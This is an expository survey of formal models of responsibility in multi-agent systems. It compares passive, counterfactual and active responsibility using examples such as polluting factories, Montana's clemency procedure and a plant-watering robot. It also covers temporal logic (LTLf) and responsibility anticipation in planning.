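# Formal models of responsibility in multi-agent systems, from single outcomes to sequences of actions

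## What does it mean for an agent to be responsible for an outcome?

In a multi-agent system, several agents act and the result depends on what all of them do. The agents may be people, companies, robots or computer programs. When the result is bad, it can be hard to tell who is responsible, because each agent can often point to what the others did. Formal models of responsibility try to settle this with a definition. A model describes mathematically what each agent could have done and what would have followed, and a definition of responsibility uses only that description to identify the agents responsible for a given outcome. These models draw on logic, game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other agents' choices) and the theory of causation.

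### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and formal models capture only some of them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which builds on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separates four. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it is a cause of that outcome. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability is exposure to legal sanction, and moral responsibility concerns whether the agent authored the outcome or is open to moral sanction for it. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) distinguishes six concepts and uses them to locate common sources of dispute.

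The formal models mostly define causal responsibility. An agent can easily have causal responsibility without moral responsibility, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry show. A young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but blame may be inappropriate if the adult had no reason to expect it. Intention, foresight, duty and capacity are all relevant to moral and legal judgments, but a description of only choices and results includes none of them.

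Formal models differ in whether they try to capture moral responsibility. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, leave it unformalised because philosophers disagree so widely about its criteria. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, start from three conditions: the person can plan and act intentionally, the person's actions have a causal link to the outcome, and the person could have acted otherwise. But they assume the first condition rather than analyse it, and they set aside values and intent, so they avoid the word "blameworthiness". Braham and Van Hees (2012), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, aim to model moral responsibility itself. Their central condition, "avoidance potential", is meant to capture the idea that a responsible agent is one from whom others could reasonably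 have demanded a different action.

It is still useful to know whether an agent was causally responsible for an outcome. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, call causal responsibility a necessary condition for both legal and moral responsibility. If that is right, an agent that was not causally responsible is neither legally nor morally responsible, but causal responsibility alone does not establish either. The claim is too strong for legal responsibility. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, points out that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. For example, an employer can be legally responsible for an employee's negligence.

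### Two small tables

Two factories, A and B, stand on a river, and each either pollutes it or does not. The fish die only if both pollute. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, take the example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

| | B pollutes | B does not pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **A pollutes** | fish die | fish live |
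| **A does not pollute** | fish live | fish live |

The factories are the agents, and polluting and not polluting are their actions. One action from each agent picks out one cell. An outcome is a statement that is true in some cells and false in others, such as "the fish die".

The other table comes from matching pennies, a game that Baier and colleagues use. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the bad event is that they choose different sides.

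| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | same side | different sides |
| **Player 1: tails** | different sides | same side |

In both tables, everyone acts once and at the same moment. Describing actions over time requires two more terms. A *history* is the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred. A *strategy* is a rule that says what an agent does at every point it might reach, including points it never reaches. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a robot that looks after a plant and decides in the morning and again in the afternoon whether to water it, knowing that it may rain. One strategy for this robot is "Water in the morning, and in the afternoon only if the morning was dry." If the morning is wet, the resulting history is the same as that of a robot that waters only in the morning regardless of the weather. In a one-shot table, the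 distinction disappears because a strategy is just an action and a history is just a cell.

### Able to prevent it, or certain to prevent it

Suppose both factories pollute and the fish die. Factory A could have kept the fish alive by not polluting, whatever Factory B did, and the same is true of B. Now suppose that Player 1 picks heads and Player 2 picks tails. Given the other's choice, each player could have prevented the mismatch by switching. But neither had a choice that guaranteed a match, because the other player could always pick the opposite.

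Much of the literature turns on this difference. An agent bears *passive responsibility* for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent could have prevented it by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed as they were. It bears *counterfactual responsibility* if the outcome happened and the agent had a choice that would have prevented it whatever the others did. To put it in symbols, let *a* be the agent's actual choice and *b* the choices that the others actually made, and let O(*a*, *b*) mean that the outcome occurs when those choices meet. Both notions require O(*a*, *b*). They then part ways:

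- passive: for some alternative *a*′, O(*a*′, *b*) is false;
- counterfactual: for some alternative *a*′, O(*a*′, *b*′) is false for every *b*′ open to the others.

Counterfactual responsibility implies passive responsibility because the others' actual choices *b* are among the possible choices *b*′. The converse fails in matching pennies, where both players are passively responsible for the mismatch but neither is counterfactually responsible.

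In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) compare passive responsibility to a courtroom accusation, in which the accuser names a strategy and says that the agent would have prevented the outcome by following it. A polluting factory has no good answer to this, but a penny player can reply that nobody could have known which side the other would pick. Baier and colleagues agree, and hold that both players caused the mismatch but, given what they knew, lacked the power to avert it. The passive test therefore seems right for identifying whose choice made a difference, but rather harsh as a ground for blame. Under the stricter test, however, no single player is responsible for the mismatch even though it was avoidable, which the literature calls a responsibility gap.

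Both tests go by alternatives, and they ignore who broke a rule or who struck whom. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle of Naumov's who braked at a yellow light, as a careful driver would, with a lorry close behind that was too heavy to stop in time. In their model the vehicles collide if the uncle brakes and do not collide if he drives on, whatever the lorry driver does. So the uncle is responsible for the collision on either test, and the lorry driver on neither. As a moral verdict on a man who was trying to obey the law and got his neck broken, this would be absurd. As a statement about who could have prevented the crash it is correct. (Whether the power to prevent something is really what responsibility rests on is itself in dispute; the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that it is not.)

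The names for the two notions vary between papers and sometimes conflict. Baier and colleagues call the weaker notion "causal" and the stronger one "strategic". Jiang and Naumov, Shi (2023) in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, and others call the stronger notion "counterfactual", whereas De Giacomo and colleagues describe passive responsibility, the weaker notion, as a counterfactual requirement. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) say in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* that they focus on passive responsibility, but their basic formula requires an action that the agents knew would prevent the outcome. This is the stronger notion's guarantee with a knowledge condition added. Naumov and Tao's "blameworthiness" is also the stronger notion, as Parker and colleagues noted in 2023 when they compared it with their own.

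Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the name "counterfactual responsibility" for yet another test. An agent passes if it belongs to some group whose combined choices were enough to bring about the outcome, but the choices of the group's other members were not enough on their own. This test gives the same result as the passive test for the mismatched pennies, but a different one when neither factory pollutes and the fish live. Each factory's restraint is enough by itself to keep the fish alive, so both pass Mu and Najib's test for the fish's survival. Neither is passively responsible, because neither could have changed that outcome alone. When comparing papers, it is safer to check whether and where a definition includes the words "whatever the others do" than to rely on its label.

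### Making it happen

An agent is *actively responsible* for an outcome if it made the outcome happen, rather than letting it happen as in passive and counterfactual responsibility. This means that the agent's own choice guaranteed the outcome and the outcome was not inevitable. In the notation above, O(*a*, *b*′) is true for every *b*′, and O is false for at least one combination of everybody's choices. Parker and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle that waits at a junction for the whole period in question. Waiting guarantees that the vehicle does not cross, so the vehicle is actively responsible for not crossing. Logicians had studied this notion earlier as deliberative "seeing to it that", in a family of logics known as STIT.

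Without the clause about inevitability, every agent in the model would be actively responsible for inevitable outcomes such as tomorrow's sunrise. The sun will rise whatever Factory A does, so every action of Factory A "guarantees" the sunrise. Shi makes the same point with the statement that 1 + 1 = 2. The passive and counterfactual definitions need no such clause, since each already requires an alternative under which the outcome does not occur.

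An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome exactly when the outcome happened and the agent had another choice that would have made it actively responsible for the opposite outcome. Factory A is counterfactually responsible for the fish dying because it polluted, the fish died, and not polluting would have guaranteed that they lived. Despite this link between the active and counterfactual notions, who is responsible for an event can depend on which of the three notions is used, as the examples show.

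| What happened | Passive | Counterfactual | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factories pollute, and the fish die | both | both | neither |
| Neither factory pollutes, and the fish live | neither | neither | both |
| The two pennies show different sides | both | neither | neither |
| The uncle brakes, and the vehicles collide | the uncle | the uncle | the uncle |

The top row is perhaps the least expected. Neither factory actively killed the fish, because neither one's pollution was enough without the other's.

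### Groups

Sometimes no agent could have prevented the outcome alone but several together could. Gladyshev and colleagues observe that most definitions follow a common three-part template, which they state for groups. A group is responsible for an outcome if:

1. the outcome occurred;
2. the group had a way to prevent it;
3. no smaller group within it had one.

A *coalition* is a group treated as choosing together. The third clause excludes groups with unnecessary members. If Factory A could have saved the fish, so could A together with every other company in the country, and without the clause that whole group would count as responsible. With the clause, the responsible groups are A alone and B alone. In the pennies example, if "a way to prevent it" means a guaranteed way, the responsible group is the pair of players, because they could have agreed on heads.

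How one reads the second clause can change the answer considerably. Baier and colleagues consider a secret ballot of eleven voters which a candidate loses by four votes to seven. If the other votes are held fixed, any two of the seven opponents could have reversed the result by switching, but no single opponent could, so the responsible groups are the pairs of opponents. If a group must instead have been able to guarantee the candidate's victory, the responsible groups are all the groups of six, because only a majority can guarantee victory in a secret ballot. Some of these groups contain all four of the candidate's supporters. This odd result follows from considering only what a group had the power to do, and not how its members voted.

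### Before and after the event

The judgements so far are all made after the event, which is usually called *responsibility attribution*. *Responsibility anticipation* means working out, before acting, what an agent could become responsible for if it follows a given strategy. The agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if there is at least one thing the others might do that would make it responsible. A factory that plans to pollute anticipates responsibility for dead fish, and a factory that plans not to pollute does not. A penny player anticipates passive responsibility for a mismatch whichever side the player picks, so anticipation doesn't help the player choose. Parker and colleagues (2024) point out that attribution cannot help an agent choose, because it is only possible after the outcome. It also requires knowing the strategies the others were following, which is difficult when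 some of them are human. Anticipation doesn't require this knowledge, because it covers everything the others might do.

### Beyond the single choice

A one-shot table leaves out most of what makes real cases hard. Some models let many steps lead to the outcome. In Shi's example from Montana, a board must recommend clemency before the governor can grant it, and the order of the two decisions affects who is counterfactually responsible when a prisoner stays in prison. Other models let the outcome itself be a pattern over time. "The two vehicles never collide" and "the plant gets water exactly once" are true or false of a whole history, and a description of its last moment may not be enough to tell which.

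The remaining extension is to judge several outcomes together. Parker and colleagues criticise most earlier work for covering only single outcomes, and give the example of a robot with five jobs to do in a shopping centre. Suppose the robot does none of them, and that it could have watered the plants or emptied the bins but not both. It could have prevented either failure, but holding it responsible for both together attributes more to it than it could have prevented.

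## What changes when agents act one after another?

When agents take turns, an agent who moves late can see what the others have done and may have a power over the result that nobody had at the start. Shi examines the consequences using Montana's procedure for executive clemency. Barry Beach was serving 100 years without parole for murder when his attorney petitioned for clemency in 2014. The Governor could free him only if a state board recommended it first, a restriction meant to prevent corruption and favouritism.

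The Board moves first. If it denies clemency, the matter is over. If it recommends clemency, the Governor either grants or refuses it. So there are three possible histories:

- **denial**: the Board denies clemency, and Beach stays in prison;
- **refusal**: the Board recommends clemency, the Governor refuses it, and Beach stays in prison;
- **release**: the Board recommends clemency, the Governor grants it, and Beach goes free.

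An *extensive form game* is a tree of possible histories that shows who moves at each point and what can follow. This game has two decision points and three endpoints. Only one path leads to each endpoint, so the endpoint is enough to identify the whole history.

### Who could have prevented it?

Counterfactual responsibility still requires that the agent had a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome. In a game of this kind, having one at some point along the history is enough, so the order of moves matters.

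In the release history, the Board could have kept Beach in prison by denying clemency, and the Governor could have done so by refusing it. Both are counterfactually responsible for his release. (Shi gives this verdict when introducing the game but names only the Governor in a later summary; the formal definition gives both.)

In the refusal history, the Governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach's imprisonment because, once the Board had recommended clemency, the Governor could have freed Beach and nobody could have stopped it. The Board is not responsible, because nothing it could have done would have guaranteed his release.

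In the denial history, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment. The Board could have recommended clemency, but the Governor might then have refused, and the Governor never had a turn. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) describes an athlete in much the same position as the Board. By staying away from the Olympics, she ensures that she will not win a gold medal, but she is not counterfactually responsible for this, because competing would not have guaranteed her one.

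Now let the Governor decide first, with the Board confirming or blocking any grant of clemency. The roles switch. A Governor who refuses is no longer counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment, since the Board might have blocked the release anyway. A Board that blocks a release the Governor has approved now is. Yet Beach still needs the support of both, and Shi and Naumov point out that the two procedures have the same one-shot table:

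| | Governor in favour | Governor against |
|---|---|---|
| **Board in favour** | Beach goes free | Beach stays in prison |
| **Board against** | Beach stays in prison | Beach stays in prison |

A definition that uses only this table cannot distinguish the two orders. If we read the table as a one-shot game, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment in any cell of the table, because an agent who must choose without knowing the other's choice cannot guarantee a release. Unlike the table, the tree shows that whoever moves second already has the other's agreement.

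This dependence on order is reasonable up to a point. A Governor who refuses after the Board recommends release cannot argue that Beach would have stayed in prison anyway, whereas one who refuses before the Board has spoken can. But the first agent to refuse still ensures that Beach stays in prison, and it is odd if nobody is responsible for that. Counterfactual responsibility does not cover this case because it requires the power to prevent an outcome, and the Board in the denial history could guarantee that Beach stayed in prison but could not prevent it.

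### Working back from the end

To make "had a strategy that would have prevented it" exact, Shi works out at which points each agent can force a given result. Let X be a set of final points, for example the two in which Beach stays in prison. Then win(*a*, X) is the smallest set of points that satisfies three rules:

1. Every final point in X belongs to it.
2. A point where *a* moves belongs to it if at least one of the next points does.
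3. A point where another agent moves belongs to it if all of the next points do.

One starts with the final points and applies the other two rules backwards until reaching the beginning of the game, a procedure known as backward induction. The difference between "at least one" and "all" is that *a* can pick its own moves but has to be ready for anything the others do. For the original clemency game, with the Board moving first, the rules give these results:

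| | At the start | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Board can force imprisonment** | yes | no |
| **Governor can force imprisonment** | yes | yes |
| **Board can force release** | no | no |
| **Governor can force release** | no | yes |

The Governor has a way to keep Beach in prison even at the start, before taking a turn. If the Board denies clemency, Beach stays in prison, and if the Board recommends it, the Governor can refuse.

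Let φ be a statement about how the game ends. Agent *a* is counterfactually responsible for φ in a history if φ is true at the end and the history includes at least one point in win(*a*, not φ), the set of points from which *a* could force φ to be false. The refusal history passes through the one point from which the Governor could force a release. The denial history never reaches that point, so nobody is counterfactually responsible in it.

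Shi proves that finding every history in which a formula about responsibility is true takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the number of points in the tree. This holds even for formulas that nest one claim inside another, such as "the Board is responsible for the Governor's being responsible". But the tree can be very large, since thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow more than a billion histories.

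### What does it mean to guarantee an outcome over several steps?

Active responsibility, the notion based on guaranteeing an outcome, comes from the logic of "seeing to it that". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces attempts at such a logic back to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100, and credits Brian Chellas with the first explicit semantics, in 1969. Belnap and Michael Perloff then based the logic on a tree of possible futures. An agent in such a tree can seldom select one future, but can rule some out by acting (*The Logic of Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009).

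In Belnap and Perloff's version, which Belnap calls the "achievement" version, an agent sees to a present fact if an earlier choice of that agent guaranteed it and the fact could otherwise have failed to hold. The "deliberative" version, which Belnap credits to Franz von Kutschera and John Horty, concerns the choice an agent is making now. Horty and Belnap define it in *The deliberative stit* (1995), and in a one-shot table it amounts to active responsibility.

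When agents act over several steps, a single choice may not guarantee any outcome, so one response is to consider an agent's whole strategy instead. An agent *strategically* sees to an outcome if its strategy guarantees the outcome whatever the others do, and the outcome was not inevitable. A Governor who has resolved to refuse any clemency the Board recommends is following such a strategy for keeping Beach in prison.

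Shi objects to using "strategically seeing to" an outcome as a notion of responsibility. If the Board denies clemency, a Governor who had resolved to refuse it has strategically seen to Beach's imprisonment, but one who had resolved to grant it has not. The history is the same in both cases, so only the Governor knows which case holds. Passive responsibility has a similar weakness once choices become strategies, because whether the Board's denial made any difference depends on what the Governor would have done.

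The other objection holds even when a strategy can be inspected, as a pre-programmed machine's may be. A Governor who only planned to refuse has done nothing. Criminal law commonly requires a guilty act, and Shi compares responsibility for the plan alone to "thoughtcrime". The objection seems right for attribution, but it has less force for anticipation, where an agent has to ask what each strategy would lead to, including in situations that may never arise.

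*Achievement* seeing-to-it avoids both objections because it depends only on the moves that agents actually made. Each move can rule out some of the ways the game might end. If an outcome occurs that was not inevitable, exactly one move in the history removed the last alternative to it, and the agent who made that move saw to the outcome. In the release history, the Board's recommendation rules out a denial, and the Governor's grant then rules out a refusal, the last way for Beach to stay in prison. So the Governor saw to his release. At the start, however, the Governor could not have guaranteed a release, because the Board could have denied clemency.

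Suppose a patient will die within a week without treatment, and the treatment is certain to work. The doctor waits six days and gives the treatment on the seventh, and the patient recovers. Giving the treatment removed the last possibility of death, so in the achievement sense the doctor saw to the cure. Yet the patient could have died on any of the first six days, so nobody would praise the doctor for ensuring the recovery.

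The achievement verdict is hardly wrong as a description of what the doctor did, since the doctor did cure the patient. Belnap wanted a way to tell which sentences describe an agent doing something. He did not offer the notion as a test for praise, and the difficulty arises when it is used as one.

### The power to guarantee it, and the last move

Shi's solution is to combine an ability with an action. An agent is responsible for seeing to φ in a history if:

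- at every point of the history, from the start to the end, the agent could force φ, so that every point belongs to win(*a*, φ);
- the agent made the move that removed the last alternative to φ.

The ability condition does not require the agent to have had any particular plan. In the denial history, even a Governor who fully intended to free Beach satisfies it, because the power to refuse was there throughout. That Governor still isn't responsible for the imprisonment, having made no move at all. Applied to all three histories, with the Board moving first, the definition gives the following results:

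| History | Could force the result throughout | Removed the last alternative | Responsible for seeing to it | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Denial** | Board and Governor | Board | Board | nobody |
| **Refusal** | Governor | Governor | Governor | Governor |
| **Release** | nobody | Governor | nobody | Board and Governor |

The Board is now responsible for the imprisonment that follows its denial. If the Governor moves first, a Governor who refuses is responsible in the same way, and so is a Board that blocks the Governor's grant. Whoever refuses sees to the imprisonment in either order, and only counterfactual responsibility depends on who moves first.

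Shi and Naumov apply the definition to the doctor by treating the case as a game against Nature, an extra agent whose moves represent events nobody controls. On the first day, the doctor can guarantee a cure. If the doctor waits, Nature moves, and one of its possible moves is the patient's death. A doctor who waits can no longer guarantee a cure, so the ability condition fails, even if the doctor gives the treatment on the seventh day. A doctor who treats the patient at once satisfies both conditions.

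The doctor who treats late still gets some credit, however. The doctor could have made death certain by never giving the treatment, and so is counterfactually responsible for the cure. If the patient had died on the third day, the doctor would have been counterfactually responsible for the death, because the doctor could have forced a cure on the first day. Under the combined definition, the doctor just does not count as having ensured the recovery, which seems right.

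Acting in turn also means that two agents can never both be responsible for seeing to the same outcome in the same history, because only one of them can remove the last alternative. In one-shot games, several agents can be responsible in this way. *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2021) gives the example of a firing squad whose members all shoot at once. Each shot is enough to kill, so each member sees to the prisoner's death, although none could have prevented it alone. If they shoot in turn, only the first to fire sees to the death. This is sensible when the shots are minutes apart, but modelling a volley as a sequence would arbitrarily single out whichever shooter came first in the tree. Shi and Naumov acknowledge that their trees cannot represent simultaneous decisions, and they assume for their main results that every agent knows all the earlier moves.

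Under the combined definition, responsibility also depends on where the tree begins, because the agent must have had the ability "from the start". If the medical example began on the seventh morning, the doctor would be responsible for seeing to the cure. If the clemency game began with a legislature that could let the Governor decide alone, a Board that denied clemency would no longer be responsible for seeing to the imprisonment, even though its act would be the same, because it would not have had the power to guarantee that outcome at the outset. Shi and Naumov say that their model is unsuited to long-term interactions with no natural starting point. Even when a case has a natural beginning, the modeller has to choose the starting point with care because it can change the verdict.

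### Could one notion replace the other?

A theory with two notions of responsibility is more complicated than a theory with one, so it is worth asking whether either notion can be expressed in terms of the other. Write C(*a*, φ) for "*a* is counterfactually responsible for φ" and S(*a*, φ) for "*a* is responsible for seeing to φ". Naumov and Tao prove that in one-shot games, C(*a*, φ) is true exactly when the following is true:

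φ and S(*a*, not S(*a*, not φ)).

In words, φ happened, and *a* saw to it that *a* did not see to the opposite. Factory A did this by polluting when it could have guaranteed that the fish lived. Philosophers have studied the second condition as "refraining" and "forbearing".

The reverse, defining seeing to a result in terms of counterfactual responsibility, is impossible even in one-shot games. Naumov and Tao compare two games in which Alice has three actions. In both games, one action guarantees a given result and another may or may not lead to it. Alice takes the third action, which guarantees the result in only one of the games. Suppose the result occurs in both. Alice saw to it only in the game where her action guaranteed it. But she had no action in either game that would have prevented the result, so counterfactual responsibility does not distinguish the two cases, and Naumov and Tao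 prove that no formula built from it does.

The one-shot formula also fails in sequential games, as the clemency game shows if S stands for Shi's combined notion. In the refusal history, the Governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach's imprisonment. The formula gives this result only if the Governor sees to it that the Governor does not see to Beach's release. But the Governor does not see to a release in any history, because the Governor lacks the power to force one at the start. Not seeing to it is therefore inevitable, and nobody can be responsible for seeing to something inevitable. So the formula wrongly implies that the Governor is not counterfactually responsible.

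Shi proves that no formula, however complicated, can define C using S or S using C. To show that S cannot express C, Shi uses a game in which one agent chooses which of two others will decide whether a statement *p* is true. No agent can force *p* or its opposite from the start, so nobody is responsible for seeing to either. As a result, any formula that uses S but not C is true in one of only four sets of histories: those where *p* is true, those where *p* is false, all of them, or none. But an agent who gets to decide, and makes *p* true, is counterfactually responsible for *p* in that history alone. No formula without C can pick out that single history, because it is not one of the four sets.

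The proof in the other direction uses a game in which two agents take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Stopping at the first turn makes *p* false, and stopping at the second or third makes it true. If the game stops at the third turn, the agent who moved first is responsible for seeing to *p*. If it stops at the second, the first agent is not responsible, because the other agent removed the last alternative. A formula that uses only C may distinguish these two histories in a short game, but Shi shows that every such formula fails to do so in some longer game. For example, a formula that contains C ten times fails in a game with thirteen turns.

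These results concern Shi's combined notion in finite games. In *Responsibility in Infinite Games*, Cui and Naumov (2024) obtain the same mutual independence for achievement seeing-to-it in games that can go on forever. In their example, a newly married couple can keep offering each other their last chocolate without end. If Alice eats it at her first opportunity, she has seen to it that somebody eats it, which until then might never have happened. They also show that the one-shot formula fails for the achievement notion in finite games, but leave open whether another formula could define one notion in terms of the other.

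## Can an agent be responsible for how a whole course of events went?

In the clemency game, all that mattered was whether Beach ended up free or in prison. Often the outcome is a pattern over the whole history, such as "the two vehicles never collide", "the plant gets water exactly once" or "the alarm always sounds right after a fault". Judging responsibility for such an outcome requires a precise language for these patterns and a way to compare the history that occurred with the histories that other choices would have produced.

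### A language for histories

The usual language is *LTLf*, short for linear temporal logic on finite traces, where a trace is the record of a history. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic to computer science in 1977 for sequences that never end, and Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi described the finite version in 2013. Its building blocks are plain statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "there is a collision". "Not", "and" and "or" combine them as usual, and four operators add time:

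- X p ("next"): there is a next moment, and p is true then;
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that;
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or later;
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later moment.

"The vehicles never collide" becomes G(not collision), and "the alarm always sounds right after a fault" becomes G(if fault, then X alarm). If w means that the plant gets water, "the plant gets water exactly once" becomes (not w) U (w and not X F w). This means that the plant gets no water until a moment when it does, and none after that.

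Some formulas give unexpected results on finite histories. The alarm formula is false if a fault occurs at the last moment, because there is no next moment in which the alarm could sound. A "weak next" operator can be used instead to allow that case. The formula F G p, which in an infinite history means that p eventually becomes true for good, means only that p is true at the last moment of a finite one.

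A program can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a history moment by moment and records only what matters for the formula. For "exactly once", it records whether there has been no watering so far, one watering, or more than one. Running the automaton alongside the game produces a larger game, whose last state determines whether the formula is true of the whole history. One can then work backwards from the end, as Shi does in game trees.

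### Agents with fixed plans

Parker and colleagues (2023) apply LTLf outcomes to agents that follow fixed plans. A plan is a list of actions, one for each time step, that the agent carries out whatever the others do. Unlike the players in Shi's trees, the agents all act at once in each step. In the main example, two vehicles approach a junction, and each can move or wait in each of two steps. A vehicle that moves alone gets across. If both move at once before either has crossed, they collide and neither can move again.

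The passive and active definitions from the one-shot tables also apply here, with plans in place of single actions. Suppose both vehicles follow the plan "move, move" and collide. Vehicle 1 is passively responsible because "wait, move" would have avoided the collision if vehicle 2 had kept its plan. Vehicle 2 is passively responsible for the same reason. Neither is actively responsible, since neither plan made a collision certain.

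Parker and colleagues add *contributive responsibility* for cases that both tests miss. For example, three people push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No single person's pushing guaranteed the fall, and no single person could have prevented it by stopping, so nobody is actively or passively responsible. An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose plans guaranteed the outcome and the other members' plans alone did not. Each pusher meets this condition when paired with one of the others. Mu and Najib call essentially the same test "counterfactual responsibility".

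Whenever an outcome was avoidable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. Suppose we start with the group of all agents, whose plans together guarantee the outcome, and remove them one at a time. When no agents are left, nothing guarantees the outcome, because it was avoidable. So removing one of the agents must have ended the guarantee, and that agent is contributively responsible.

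The distinction between passive and contributive responsibility disappears when an agent looks ahead. In this model, an agent must consider different starting states as well as different actions by the others. (Vehicle 1, for instance, does not know whether vehicle 2 has already crossed.) Suppose an agent is contributively responsible because its group's plans together guaranteed the outcome, but the other members' plans alone did not. Then, even with those members' plans fixed, the agent and everyone outside the group could have acted in some way that avoided the outcome. If the outsiders act that way but the agent keeps its actual plan, the outcome still occurs, because the whole group is following its plans. The agent alone could have prevented it by changing its plan, so it is passively responsible in that case and should have anticipated this.

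Parker and colleagues derive a result about coordination from these two facts. Suppose several agents share a goal but cannot communicate, and each picks a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for the goal's failure. They will then achieve the goal if some combination of plans can achieve it. If an achievable goal failed, some agent would be contributively responsible for the failure and would have anticipated passive responsibility, contrary to the assumption. For example, drivers at a junction with many vehicles can avoid a collision if each avoids the risk of being responsible for one, even though no single driver can guarantee that there will be no collision.

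The result depends on every agent having a plan of this kind, and in matching pennies no agent has one. Each vehicle at the junction does have one, but the only such plan is to stay put. The vehicles therefore avoid a collision, but none of them crosses, and each is actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

When plans are fixed, deciding whether an agent bears or anticipates passive responsibility is NP-complete, which is fairly easy by the standards of the field. Many scheduling and routing problems that programs routinely solve at moderate sizes are in the same class. Parker and colleagues also outline how existing planning software could do the check. To test anticipation, the planner runs two copies of the world. The other agents must act identically in both, and the agent follows its intended plan only in the first. If the planner finds a scenario in which the outcome occurs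 in the first copy but not the second, the agent anticipates passive responsibility.

### What would the others have done?

A fixed plan poorly describes a driver who brakes on seeing another car, so De Giacomo and colleagues let the agent follow a strategy instead. They combine everything else, including any other agents, into a single "environment" with its own strategy. In each step the agent moves first and the environment responds. The permitted environment strategies are those that always comply with an *environment specification*, which is itself an LTLf formula.

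This creates a difficulty that fixed plans do not have. The passive test changes the agent's choices and holds the others' constant. The history shows the others' plans if they follow plans, but if they follow strategies, it shows only how they responded to what the agent did, not how they would have responded to something else. For example, if one car moves off and another then swerves into a wall, the history includes the swerve but not what the second driver would have done had the first car waited.

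De Giacomo and colleagues accordingly give two definitions of attribution:

- **Given the environment's strategy**, the agent is passively responsible if the outcome occurred and another agent strategy would have avoided it against that same environment strategy.
- **Given only the history**, the agent is passively responsible if at least one permitted environment strategy fits the history and makes the agent responsible in the first sense.

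An environment strategy describes how the others would react to the agent's actions. When only the history is known, the agent is held responsible if the accusation holds under at least one permitted strategy that fits the history, even an unlikely one. If the accusation had to hold under every such strategy, almost nobody would be responsible for anything under a loose specification, because there is nearly always some strategy under which things would have gone wrong anyway.

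### Responsibility without an excuse

De Giacomo and colleagues define a stronger notion than passive responsibility, which excludes agents who, like the penny player, have the excuse of not knowing what the other would do. Strategy A *dominates* strategy B for a given goal if A achieves the goal against every permitted environment strategy against which B achieves it. A *strictly* dominates B if A also succeeds against at least one permitted environment strategy against which B fails.

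An agent bears *inexcusable passive responsibility* for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent had an alternative strategy that

1. dominates its actual strategy for the goal of avoiding the outcome, and
2. would have avoided the outcome against the environment's actual strategy.

Not knowing what the environment would do does not excuse such an agent, because the alternative was at least as good in every permitted case. Condition 2 ties responsibility to the event, so an agent with a foolish strategy is not responsible when nothing it could have done would have helped. The published version of the paper, *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025), renames the two notions "weak" and "strong" passive responsibility.

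### The plant, worked through

The plant-watering robot decides twice, in the morning and in the evening, whether to water the plant, each time before it sees the weather for that half of the day. The specification allows rain at any time. The goal is for the plant to get water exactly once. If the robot waters the plant and it rains in the same half-day, that counts as twice.

If it rains only in the evening, a robot that waters only in the morning misses the goal because the plant gets water twice. Had the robot never watered, the rain alone would have watered the plant once, as the goal requires. The robot is therefore passively responsible, but De Giacomo and colleagues find that it has an excuse because no other strategy dominates its own, meaning that none does better in some cases without doing worse in others. Never watering, for example, would have failed on a dry day, when the robot's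 strategy would have succeeded.

A robot that waters both morning and evening has no such excuse. Its strategy fails whatever the weather, so every alternative dominates it, and never watering would have worked on that day. If we assume for now that the robot's actions don't affect the weather, we can apply the same definitions to each kind of weather. The numbers count waterings, and the verdicts are about whether the robot is responsible for missing the goal.

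| Robot's strategy | Dry all day | Rain only in the morning | Rain only in the evening | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Water both times** | 2, inexcusable | 3, inexcusable | 3, inexcusable | 4, not responsible |
| **Water only in the morning** | 1, goal achieved | 2, passive | 2, passive | 3, not responsible |
| **Never water** | 0, passive | 1, goal achieved | 1, goal achieved | 2, not responsible |

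In the last column, even the robot that waters twice is not responsible, because no strategy could have produced exactly one watering in that weather. But these verdicts change if the judge knows only the history. One example is the robot that waters only in the morning, on a day when it rains both times. Under one permitted environment strategy that fits this history, the morning would have been dry if the robot had not watered, and it would then have rained in the evening. Never watering would have succeeded against that strategy, so the robot is passively responsible on the history alone. This reasoning would be silly for rain, but quite sensible if the second source of water were a neighbour with a hose.

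### Which kinds of responsibility can an agent avoid?

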